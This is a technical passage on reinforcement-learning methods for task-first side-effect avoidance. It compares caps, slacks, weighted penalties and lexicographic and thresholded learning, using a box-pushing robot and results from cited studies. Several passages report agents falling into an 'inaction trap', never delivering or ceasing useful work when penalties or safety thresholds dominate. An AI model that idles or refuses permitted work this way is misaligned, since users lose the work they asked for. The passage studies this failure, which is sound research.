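Miura and colleagues point out that a constrained MDP requires the designer to know suitable limits beforehand, and that too tight a limit leaves the problem with no solution. The table shows how this affects the box, giving the average time and damage of the best randomized policy under a slack of 2 minutes, a fixed time limit of 12 minutes and a cap of 6 points. All three give the same averages in the original room.

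| Change | Slack of 2 minutes | Time limit of 12 minutes | Cap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min, 6 points | 12 min, 6 points | 12 min, 6 points |
| Every route takes 5 minutes longer | 17 min, 6 points | No solution | 17 min, 6 points |
| The rug is twice as delicate | 12 min, 12 points | 12 min, 12 points | 13.5 min, 6 points |
| Route C takes 20 minutes longer | 12 min, 7 points | 12 min, 7 points | 15.3 min, 6 points |
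| Carpet adds 8 points to every route | 12 min, 14 points | 12 min, 14 points | No solution |

When every route takes 5 minutes longer, no route meets the fixed time limit, because even the fastest now takes 15 minutes. The slack planner's limit moves to 17 minutes, so its choice of route doesn't change. The capped planner's choice doesn't change either, because the damage is the same as before. The slack planner is never more than 2 minutes slower than the fastest route, but its damage ranges from 6 to 14 points. The capped planner keeps the damage at 6 points, but its delay grows to more than 5 minutes when route C becomes slow.

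The main weakness of a cap is that it can be impossible to meet. If the carpet runs from wall to wall, every policy does at least 8 points of damage, so no policy meets a cap below 8. The designer can fix this by first finding the least damage that any policy does and then adding an allowance to it. For the carpeted room, an allowance of 6 points gives a cap of 14. This method is lexicographic planning with slack, with protecting the carpet ranked first and the slack measured in points of damage.

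A constrained MDP can also put a limit on the task reward. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) looks for a varied set of policies and requires each to earn at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. This is a percentage slack on the task, but the second objective is variety rather than limiting side effects.

### When a cap is the better choice

A cap suits cases where someone outside the job has already set the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, list safety levels, fairness limits and computing budgets among the requirements that developers of machine-learning systems face. In one of their examples, a model for a phone or other device can't ship if it exceeds its memory budget. The device's memory is fixed, so the limit applies however much accuracy the developer would give up to meet it.

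A cap also suits damage that adds up over many jobs. Suppose a cleaning contract covers 600 points of damage a month and the robot makes 100 deliveries. That allows an average of 6 points per delivery, and the household doesn't care which deliveries do the damage. A cap can limit the expected total directly, whereas a slack would need recalculating whenever the furniture moved.

Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated cap helps accountability, because other people can check whether it is met and object when someone relaxes it. A stated slack lets people check the robot's task performance in the same way. A user who knows that the robot may take at most 5 extra minutes on average can time it.

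These methods work only if the penalty is trustworthy. A cap on litres of water or on the number of privacy violations limits something an inspector can count, but an inspector can't count a score that a random forest predicts from a few hundred rejected pushes. For serious harm, the designer should still use a cap, as in the forbidden tier from the section on ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares the methods on a path past an unsafe region. Ranking safety first or capping risk at zero leads round the region, while a penalty or a cap above zero leads through part of it.

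### Adding the two costs together

A weighted penalty turns the two objectives into one:

$$\min_{\pi}\; V_1(\pi) + w\,V_2(\pi)$$

The weight w is the number of minutes that the user would spend to avoid one point of damage. The routes then score as follows:

$$A:\ 10+10w \qquad B:\ 12+7w \qquad C:\ 15$$

Route A has the lowest score when w is below 0.5, and route C does when w is above 0.5. Route B never has the lowest score, because it would need w above 2/3 to beat A and below 3/7 to beat C. At w = 0.5, A and C both score 15 and B scores 15.5.

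A policy is *supported* if some weight makes it the best choice, and *unsupported* if no weight does, even though no other single policy is at least as good on both objectives. Route B is unsupported. On a graph of damage against time, it lies above the straight line from A to C, which passes through 6 points at 12 minutes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general rule that a planner using weighted sums needs only the policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between policies.

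If the robot may randomize and only averages matter, leaving out B is no loss, because the mixture of A and C does better. If the robot has to take one fixed route, B is the only option between the fastest route and the cleanest. A slack of 2 minutes will select it, but no weight will.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which every intermediate choice is unsupported, meaning that no weight selects it. A setting x runs from 0 to π/2, the task cost is cos x, and the harm is sin x. If the user wants the lowest cost with harm of at most 0.6, the best choice has harm 0.6 and cost 0.8. But a weight on harm below 1 always gives cost 0 and harm 1, and a weight above 1 always gives cost 1 and harm 0. Someone raising the weight would see the system jump from ignoring the harm to avoiding it completely.

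Weights also depend on the units of damage. If the designer scores the routes at 100, 70 and 0 instead of 10, 7 and 0, the weight at which the robot changes route drops from 0.5 to 0.05. A designer who forgets to adjust the weight can get different behaviour. A cap of 6 would also have to become 60. A slack of 2 minutes still gives the same policy, because the planner only compares the routes' damage scores with each other.

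### Why the right weight is not enough

Every limit in a constrained MDP has a *multiplier*, the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. For a slack of 2 minutes, the multiplier is 2 points of damage per minute, as calculated in the section on exact planning. Its reciprocal, 0.5 minutes per point, is the penalty weight at which A and C tie.

A designer who finds the multiplier and uses it as a weight still needs the limit. *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) both call the belief that the weight is enough the scalarization fallacy. At w = 0.5, always taking A, always taking C and every mixture of the two score 15, including the mixture that takes A six times in ten and averages 12 minutes. An ordinary MDP solver will return A or C, depending on how it breaks ties, so the user who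 wanted 2 minutes of delay gets none or 5.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems the multiplier works as a weight, in the sense that the constrained solution is among the best for that weight. If the task cost is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, the constrained solution is the only best one. Planning with randomized policies is convex, but the trade-off for the box is a straight line from A to C, so the tie remains.

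*ReLOAD* notes that the fallacy does not apply to extreme limits. With a slack of 0 the answer is A, with a slack of 5 or more it is C, and a weight on the correct side of 0.5 finds the answer in each case. The fallacy affects slacks between 0 and 5.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the weight until the limit holds, as the planning algorithm CARL does. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, the rule after each update of the agent is

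$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)$$

Here Ĉ is the average number of violations in recent runs, d is the cap, and η controls how fast the weight λ changes. In this formula η is a step size, not a slack. The rule keeps λ between zero and a maximum. The user states the cap in violations and does not have to choose the weight. The paper compares this rule with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, which can reach only points on the convex hull.

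### When a weight can reproduce the ranking

With no slack, a weight can do everything that the ranking does, as long as the MDP is finite and the designer knows it completely. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Let g be the gap between the best task value and the next best, and let D be the largest difference in damage between any two policies. Then any weight in the range

$$0 < w < \frac{g}{D}$$

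reproduces the strict order. A policy that isn't the fastest loses at least g minutes, and the damage it avoids is worth at most wD minutes, which is less than g. So only the fastest policies can win, and among those the weight favours the least damaging. Randomized policies can't do better, because an MDP with one cost always has an optimal deterministic policy.

For the box, g is 2 and D is 10, so any weight below 0.2 works. Suppose a second 10-minute route does only 4 points of damage. At w = 0.1, it scores 10.4, against 11 for A, 12.7 for B and 15 for C, so the robot takes it, as the strict order requires.

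In a large model, the weight w that keeps the task first may be too small to use. With γ at 0.95, a one-minute delay 200 steps ahead counts as about 0.000035 minutes. If each step can do 10 points of damage, the discounted damage of two policies can differ by up to 200 points, so w might have to be below 0.0000002. An avoidable 10-point stain would then count as less than two millionths of a minute, too little to affect a solver that stops within 0.01 minutes of the optimum. Solving for time first and then for damage avoids this, although the planner still needs a small tolerance for ties.

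Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can't always reproduce the policy of a lexicographic MDP. Their Proposition 6 uses four states in two pairs, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other state of its pair. They state the proof in terms of rewards, but the table gives costs that fit the proof's weights.

| State | Minutes per step | Damage per step | Objective ranked first |
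|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Time |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Damage |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Time |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Damage |

The lexicographic policy stays put in every state because staying takes no time, which comes first in states 1 and 3, and does no damage, which comes first in states 2 and 4. A weighted planner stays in both state 1 and state 2 only if the two states have the same weighted total of time and damage, which requires w = 2. It stays in both state 3 and state 4 only if w = 0.5, so no single weight makes it stay in all four.

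The proof sets the slack to zero and relies on an order of objectives that changes from state to state. A task-first planner uses the same order in every state, and with zero slack, a small enough weight on side effects reproduces its policy. The proposition therefore has little bearing on the box example. Weights fail there because the slack requires route B or one particular mixture of A and C.

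A designer who already knows the right policy can always write a single cost function that produces it. In the four-state example, a cost of one minute for each move and zero for staying would work. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a simpler, single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But the designer has to know the policy before writing the cost function, and the same function may produce a different policy when the room changes.

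### The weighted baseline in the 2022 experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their planner with a weighted penalty based on an impact regularizer by Krakovna and colleagues. The regularizer's assumptions don't hold in their problems, so they replaced its distance from a baseline state with the penalty the robot had learned from random queries. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, because the task has priority, and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. In box-pushing, a weight of 0.8 makes a push over the most sensitive surface count as much as 8 extra steps.

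The weighted planner did poorly with the learned penalty at every query budget. It did much better with a perfect penalty, and sometimes came close to an ideal planner with complete information about side effects.

Errors in the size of the penalty probably explain part of the gap, because they affect a weighted planner more. Suppose the robot predicts penalties of 5, 3.5 and 0 for the three routes, half the true values. At w = 0.8, route A totals 10 + 4 = 14 and route C totals 15, so the robot takes A. With the true penalties, A would total 18 and the robot would take C. A planner with a slack of 5 minutes takes C in both cases, because halving every penalty leaves the order of the routes unchanged.

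The comparison still favours slack more than it should. They estimated the slack separately for each problem, but the weighted planner's results are for a single weight. If the learned penalties were too low, the weight needed might have been above 0.9, outside the range they tried. With the halved scores, for example, the robot takes C only if w is above 1. They also reported the weighted planner's damage but not its delivery time, so some of the extra damage may have allowed a faster delivery. The experiment is good evidence that a weighted planner needs more accurate penalties, but weaker evidence that slack gives a better balance.

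### What happens when people tune the weight

According to Lindner and colleagues, designers usually set the weight on an impact penalty by starting with a high value, at which the agent does little or nothing, and lowering it until the agent behaves well. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's finding that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely, and they warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps can skip that range.

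A small change to the box gives such a range. Suppose route B does 5.5 points of damage instead of 7. The weighted penalty now selects B, but only for weights between 0.44 and 0.55. A designer who lowers the weight from 1 in steps of 0.2 gets route C at 0.6 and route A at 0.4, and so misses B. The range for a slack is wide, since with fixed routes any value from 2 minutes up to 5 gives B.

A planner can also end up doing nothing when the weight is high. Suppose route C is closed, γ is 0.95, and the robot may wait forever, which counts as 20 discounted minutes. The robot takes A if w is below 2/3 and B if w is between 2/3 and about 1.14. Above that, it waits forever and never delivers the box. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties that a program can check, calls this the inaction trap. Agents that received the penalty but no reward for results ended every training run with zero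 success. The paper recommends penalizing only what the agent does, not what it fails to do, and also giving credit for acceptable behaviour.

A larger penalty weight doesn't always reduce harm either. *BSO* (2026) trains a small language model to be helpful and harmless, and varies the safety penalty from 5 to 50. At low values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly more harmless. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, the model increasingly avoided risky topics, but its harmlessness score dropped.

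The effect of a weight also depends on how the training algorithm applies it. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. When the algorithm added weighted penalties to the reward, the smallest weight tried, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to their minimum, and raising it further, up to 1, made little difference. When the algorithm applied the weights to *advantages*, which measure how much better one attempt did than comparable ones, lava visits changed more gradually with the weight and agents reached the goal more often.

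Tuning the weight also takes time. Ramirez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers wanted a neural network to use only half of its parameters. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. A method that adjusts its own weight needed only one. In another test, the target was an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, while the self-adjusting method did for a wide range of step sizes. Trying a weight takes less compute in planning, because it requires solving one MDP instead of training a network.

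Even a penalty that works lowers task performance by an amount that nobody stated in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for other teams, where some favours can harm a team that isn't present. The penalty cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the teams that asked fell by the same amount. That may be a good trade, but the designer learned the size of the loss only after choosing the penalty, whereas a slack would have set the allowed loss first. When automatic checks reported errors caused downstream, the results suggest that agents kept granting favours and found safer ways to do them, which resembles going round the rug instead of refusing to deliver the box.

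No weight can fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose penalty counts the mass of its waste, whether harmless or toxic. With a high weight the plant shuts down, and with a lower one it may choose a process that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Slack has the same problem, since the planner would use the allowed loss of production to reduce the mass of the waste.

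### The case for weights

A weighted penalty is much simpler to compute, because the designer solves a single ordinary MDP and gets a deterministic policy. Miura and colleagues recommend this approach when the designer knows the exact trade-off between the objectives. The household that spends 35 seconds scrubbing out each point of damage, and values the robot's time as much as its own, knows this trade-off. Its weight is 35/60, or about 0.58, and the robot should take route C, which scores 15 against 15.8 for A. Asking that household for a slack would only make it convert a figure it already has into one that depends on the room.

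A weight also avoids long detours for trivial gains. In the earlier case where route C brushes the fringe of the rug, a robot using a weight would take the garden route only if w were above 50, whereas a robot with a slack of 30 minutes always takes it. A slack also has a sharp cutoff. A planner with fixed routes can't choose a clean route that takes one second longer than the slack allows, but with a weight the extra second hardly matters.

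With a weighted penalty, the robot's choice in one place doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose half of all deliveries start in the hall, where going round a 10-point rug takes 1 extra minute, and half start in the study, where it takes 5. With a weight of 0.3, the robot goes round in the hall and straight across in the study, whatever the mix of deliveries. Under a cap of 5 points on average, it makes the same choices for this mix, but if every delivery starts in the study, it goes round there half the time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* points out that the best policy for a constrained MDP may depend on the starting states, and a slack on the average delay has the same defect. A weighted penalty also has no allowance that the robot could use twice by replanning at every door.

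The lack of an allowance is also the drawback, since nothing limits the total delay. At a weight of 0.58, a robot that passes a hundred such study rugs in a row goes round all of them and arrives 500 minutes late. A household that values a clean rug at that rate should be content, but a wrong weight or too high a penalty leads to the same delay.

The designer can combine the methods by minimizing the weighted sum under a limit on time:

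$$\min_{\pi}\; V_1(\pi) + w\,V_2(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1(\pi) \le V_1^* + \delta$$

This is still a constrained MDP with one limit, so the exact planner can solve it. With a weight of 0.58 and a slack of 30 minutes, the robot accepts the dirty fringe and takes route C. With the same weight and a slack of 2 minutes, it returns to the mixture of A and C that averages 12 minutes. The user has to supply both a weight and a slack, but an error in the weight can no longer delay the task by more than the slack.

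## Learning a task-first policy by trial and error

Every planner described so far needs a model of what each action does. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such model, so it has to push the box about, time itself and estimate how long each route takes. The usual method is *Q-learning*. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, pays a cost $c$ and ends up in state $s'$, it updates its estimate of that action's total cost:

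$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one trial moves the estimate. A task-first robot keeps one table of estimates for time and another for damage. It also has to take random actions now and then, because otherwise it might never retry a route that looked slow the first time.

The limits on lost time in earlier sections hold for a finished policy, but a robot may dirty the rug and run late many times while learning one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithms aim for a safe final policy but guarantee nothing about the trials that lead to it.

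### Thresholds, slacks and an unknown optimum

The robot can apply a threshold knowing only how long a route takes, but to apply a slack it also needs to know the fastest time, which it is still learning.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot has used routes B and C often enough to know that they take 12 and 15 minutes, but it has tried A only once, so its estimate for A is 5 minutes. With a slack of 5.5 minutes, the limit is 10.5, and B and C both exceed it. The robot therefore takes A again, which raises the estimate to 7.5 and the limit to 13. B now qualifies, and the robot switches to it because it is cleaner. From then on, only a random trial of A can correct the estimate for A. C qualifies after the fifth trial of A, when the limit reaches 15.2. With a threshold of 15.5 minutes, the robot could have chosen C from the start.

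The threshold's drawback is that it does not change when the job gets longer. But a thresholded learner can still choose a route when none meets the threshold. If the user asks for 8 minutes, no route is fast enough, so the learner takes the fastest one.

### Thresholded Q-learning

Gábor and colleagues built the threshold into the estimates. Converted to costs, their rule for the first objective is

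$$\hat Q_1(s,a) = \max\left\{\tau,\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[C_1(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} \hat Q_1(s',a')\right]\right\}$$

where τ is the threshold. Any total below τ counts as τ, so all the routes that are fast enough tie, and the damage estimates break the tie. With a threshold of 12 minutes, the times for A, B and C become 12, 12 and 15, and the robot takes B. A learner replaces the sum over next states with the results of its own trials.

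This works for the box because each route is a single action. Tercan and Prabhu show how it fails in longer jobs. Q-learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, in which the cost of an action is the cost of this step plus the cost of the best action in the next state. That is correct only if the robot will take the best action next. A robot with time to spare often takes a slower, cleaner one instead, so its estimates are based on actions it won't take. LVI has the same mismatch, which is why its guarantee has to allow for a loss at every step.

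According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that the method fails when the thresholded quantity accumulates over the task, because it ignores how much has already accumulated. Suppose the first half of a robot's job takes 10 minutes whatever it does, and in the second half it can cross a rug in 4 minutes or go round it in 9. The threshold for the whole job is 15 minutes, so the robot should cross the rug and finish in 14. At the halfway point, however, its estimates cover only the remaining time. Both 4 and 9 are under 15, so it goes round the rug and finishes in 19.

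### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu report another failure, which matters more here because it arises in the task-first order, where reaching the goal ranks above avoiding damage.

In their example, a small maze, the goal is two steps from the start, but the direct path crosses a bad tile and the clean detour takes four steps. If each step takes a minute, setting off on the detour loses 2 minutes. On the last cell before the goal, the agent can also walk into the wall, which loses 1 minute and does no damage. Any per-action slack that permits the detour therefore also permits walking into the wall, and the agent may do so forever. This is the waiting trap from the section on LVI.

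They consider the case where the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so discounting is its only reason to hurry. For a reward R, the slack must be below R(1 − γ) to rule out the wall and at least Rγ(1 − γ²) to allow the detour. At γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the slack would have to be both below 0.05 and at least 0.093. No slack satisfies both conditions unless γ is below about 0.62, and designers normally set γ close to 1.

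A threshold does no better in this maze. With discounting and a threshold equal to the full reward, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent considers only speed and walks over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, so the agent has no need to go to the goal.

A second maze has four rows of bad tiles between the start and the goal. Two rows carry a penalty of 5 and two a penalty of 4, and going round any row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent with limited time would go round the two rows with the higher penalty and straight over the others. But a threshold loose enough to allow a detour at the start is even looser near the goal, so the agent goes round all four rows. A single slack fails too, much as LVI failed with the four rooms.

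### Repairs that keep the tables

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs. They first had the agent learn from the actions it took instead of the best ones available, and its policy oscillated constantly. Using the time estimates to break ties on damage helped with the wall, but it required a second limit, on damage, and success depended heavily on the combination of the two limits. They also tried computing the time estimates from whichever action the damage estimates would select. This removed the agent's false optimism but created a cycle in which a detour looks acceptable, the agent plans to take it, the plan makes the detour look worse, and the agent drops it. A buffer around the limit stops the switching, but the final policy then depends on the starting estimates.

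The repair with the strongest theoretical support adds the remaining allowance to the state. For example, a driver crosses the country on a fixed toll budget and wants to end up in the most enjoyable city. The state is the driver's location and remaining money. The driver gets a reward only on arrival, equal to the pleasure of the city if the tolls stayed within budget, or a penalty proportional to the overspending if they didn't. This is an ordinary problem with one objective, so the usual convergence proofs apply. The box robot's state would likewise include its remaining minutes. Since a slack is measured from the fastest time, the robot would have to learn that time first, then set its initial allowance to that time plus the slack.

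*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes one drawback. An agent that tracks its allowance must keep receiving the costs after training. This is easy when the allowance is in minutes, because a robot can carry a clock, but much harder when it covers damage that only a person can judge. With several ranked thresholds, the designer also has to find out how many of them one policy can meet. Tercan and Prabhu warn that it is very hard to tell whether a set of thresholds is impossible to meet or is just taking a long time to learn.

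### When learning provably settles

Skalse and colleagues give conditions under which a learner does arrive at the right policy. In their *lexicographic Q-learning*, the minimum in the update covers only those actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on every higher-ranked objective. The tolerance is a per-action slack, η, but it has a different job. If two routes both take 10 minutes, the robot's estimates might be 9.98 and 10.01, and a robot with no tolerance would treat the first as faster and ignore the damage. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy under the strict order if:

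- there are finitely many states and actions, and the costs are bounded;
- γ is below 1, or every policy is certain to end;
- the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares do not, which also means that the agent has to try every action in every state endlessly;
- the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state.

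A learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial of an action meets the third condition, but the constant rate of 0.5 in the example above does not.

Skalse and colleagues call the fourth condition, that the tolerance be smaller than the smallest difference between values, "quite strong", since nobody knows that difference beforehand. In the box example it is 2 minutes, between routes A and B, so the tolerance has to be below 2 minutes and the robot always ends up on route A. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a slack large enough to change the route. Read literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, the only cases in which damage affects the choice under the strict order, so it presumably means the smallest difference between unequal values.

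The result for larger tolerances is weaker. In the long run, the policy's loss on the first objective is at most η/(1 − γ), the same limit as for LVI. The second objective ends up at most η/(1 − γ) worse than under the strict order, but there is no limit for the third, because the extra freedom may lead the agent to actions that are good for the second objective and very bad for the third. The result also does not rule out a policy that never stops changing.

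### Adjusting the policy directly

*Policy gradient* methods store the policy as a set of numbers, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that improves the average result. They can avoid the maze problems because they evaluate whole runs and don't need a correct value for every action.

Skalse and colleagues' version reduces the damage while keeping the time within a tolerance of the best level reached so far, using a multiplier that adjusts itself as in the section on weights. It learns all the objectives at once, but takes slower steps for the lower-ranked ones. They prove that if the underlying algorithm finds a local or global optimum with one objective, the lexicographic version finds the corresponding ranked optimum, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training, so this version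 again ranks time strictly above damage. Keeping the tolerance at the user's slack would give the task-first problem, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Another approach changes each learning step. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The step that shortens the delivery fastest is (1, 0), and the step that reduces damage fastest is (−1, 1). The second step would also lengthen the delivery, so the learner removes the part that conflicts with the first and moves along (0, 1). Tercan and Prabhu point out that this step can still lengthen the delivery, because the relationship is curved and the time stays unchanged only at first. Their method therefore tilts the step slightly towards the higher-ranked objective, by 2 degrees in one test.

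They trained it on mazes, ten times for each order of objectives. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, seven of the ten runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of trials. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, only four did. That is better than thresholded Q-learning, which can't solve this kind of maze, but someone using the method at home would want it to be more reliable.

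Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, choose the step closest to what the lowest-ranked objective wants among all the steps that harm none of the objectives:

$$\min_{d}\ \lVert d-g_M\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i\cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every objective } i$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction that improves objective i fastest, and M is the lowest-ranked objective. If the objectives conflict badly, the only permitted step may be zero, and learning stalls. So at each update the learner picks a number N at random and works only on the top N objectives, which ensures that it regularly works on the higher-ranked ones.

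They tested this on a simulated agent that had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table shows how many of these objectives each method achieved after a million steps, evaluated over ten runs.

| Method | One goal | Two goals | Two goals, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's tilted steps | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
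| Skalse and colleagues' multipliers | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| LPPG-RL without random subsets | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| LPPG-RL | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With one goal, the other three methods scored higher for reaching it, between 704 and 740 compared with 427 for this method, but they failed to avoid the obstacle. Safety ranks above the goal here, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a robot whose task comes first.

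In a second test, which is closer to that case, a simulated humanoid had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL's total reward was 624, against 620 for a standard learner with a weighted sum, a difference well within the variation between runs. LPPG-RL scored much higher on moving forward (108 against 62) and used less energy, but scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571). Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the random subsets, which leave only part of the training for the first objective.

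The convergence theorem also has a gap. Each objective limits the step size to an amount proportional to $g_i\cdot d$, and the smallest limit applies. In the two-number example, $g_1\cdot d$ is 0, so the largest permitted step is zero. The same happens whenever the method alters a step to protect a higher-ranked objective, which is the situation it was designed for. The method also has an optional allowance, set to zero in these tests, that lets an objective get slightly worse at each update. This allowance can't replace the user's slack, because small losses over thousands of updates can add up to any amount.

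### Experiments that rank low impact first

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, reverse the task-first order. Their thresholded agent first keeps its impact on its surroundings acceptable, then does the task as well as it can. They measure impact with a *potential*, a number attached to each state of the world, and penalize the agent for changes in it. A robot that moves a chair out of its way would lose reward, then regain it on putting the chair back. Nobody has to write a penalty for each task, and the agent doesn't need to remember everything it has disturbed.

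Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, describe the tasks, which they reused with some changes:

- **Bottles.** The agent carries two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can take both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each cell in between. In one version it can pick a dropped bottle up again, and in the other the bottle breaks.
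- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the way. Pushing it down into a corner is quick and can't be undone. Pushing it to the left takes more steps and can be.
- **Doors.** The agent can take a corridor in 10 moves, go through two doors and leave them open in 6, or close them behind it in 8.

In Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of the bottles task, the corridor has three cells between its ends. An agent carrying both bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one in each cell, so it drops one on 27% of crossings. Carrying the bottles one at a time is safe but takes two more crossings. In the doors task, a task-first planner with a slack of 2 moves would close the doors, as the designers wanted.

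Vamplew and colleagues report that their potential-based measure worked well, but that agents of this kind have trouble with noisy estimates. With a threshold, a small error can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the box robot's threshold is 12 minutes and route B takes exactly 12. Each time its estimate for B drifts to 12.1, the robot switches to A and dirties more of the rug, and each time the estimate drifts back, the robot returns to B. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) report that some agents in these experiments also stopped doing anything useful during learning when the risk of breaking the safety threshold became too high. Skalse and colleagues saw something similar on a grid with unsafe squares. Their value-based agent, which ranked safety first, was the safest agent tested but earned no reward for the task.

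### A smooth function in place of the threshold

Smith and colleagues doubt that designers can always name a suitable threshold in advance. They also find it odd to give an objective full priority up to some level and none beyond it. Their alternative passes each objective's value x through a curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

A gain of 0.11 makes up for a loss of 0.1, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of nearly 200 million. The function therefore behaves like a weighted sum when losses are small and like a ranking when they are large.

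Agents trained for 5,000 attempts at each task, and the training was repeated 100 times. The table gives the average score during learning, where higher is better. The score combines task reward and side effects, and one unit of side effect counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task reward. The last two columns are for agents that add the two objectives.

| Task | Threshold on side effects | Smooth function | Plain sum | Sum with side effects × 100 |
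|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

The smooth function scored higher than the threshold on three of the four tasks and did far worse on Sokoban. Once learning was over, the threshold and the best of the new functions performed about equally, so the advantage is in making fewer mistakes during learning, which matters for a robot that learns in someone's living room. To find out why the smooth function did better, Smith and colleagues rounded one objective's values into steps before applying the curve. As the steps grew from 0.01 to 1 to 100, the score on breakable bottles fell from 6.61 to 4.08 to 1.39. This supports their explanation that a smooth function lets the agent learn from small differences, which a threshold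 hides. When they applied the curve to each reward instead of to the estimated totals, the advantage disappeared on breakable bottles, and the smooth agent did much worse than the threshold on doors.

Unlike a ranking, the smooth function also depends on units. If the costs of the three box routes are treated as negative values, the robot takes route A when time is measured in minutes, because the curve turns a loss of 15 into one of more than 3 million. It takes route C when time is measured in hours. On Sokoban, multiplying the side-effect values by 10 raised the smooth agent's score from −10.29 to 10.92.

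Even the threshold was sensitive to scale, since the same change lowered its score on breakable bottles from 1.81 to −0.22. The table's last column shows that a plain sum beat the original threshold on every task once side effects counted a hundred times as much, but that result depended on finding the right weight. With a weight of 10, the sum did even better on unbreakable bottles and doors, slightly worse on breakable bottles, and scored −14.95 on Sokoban.
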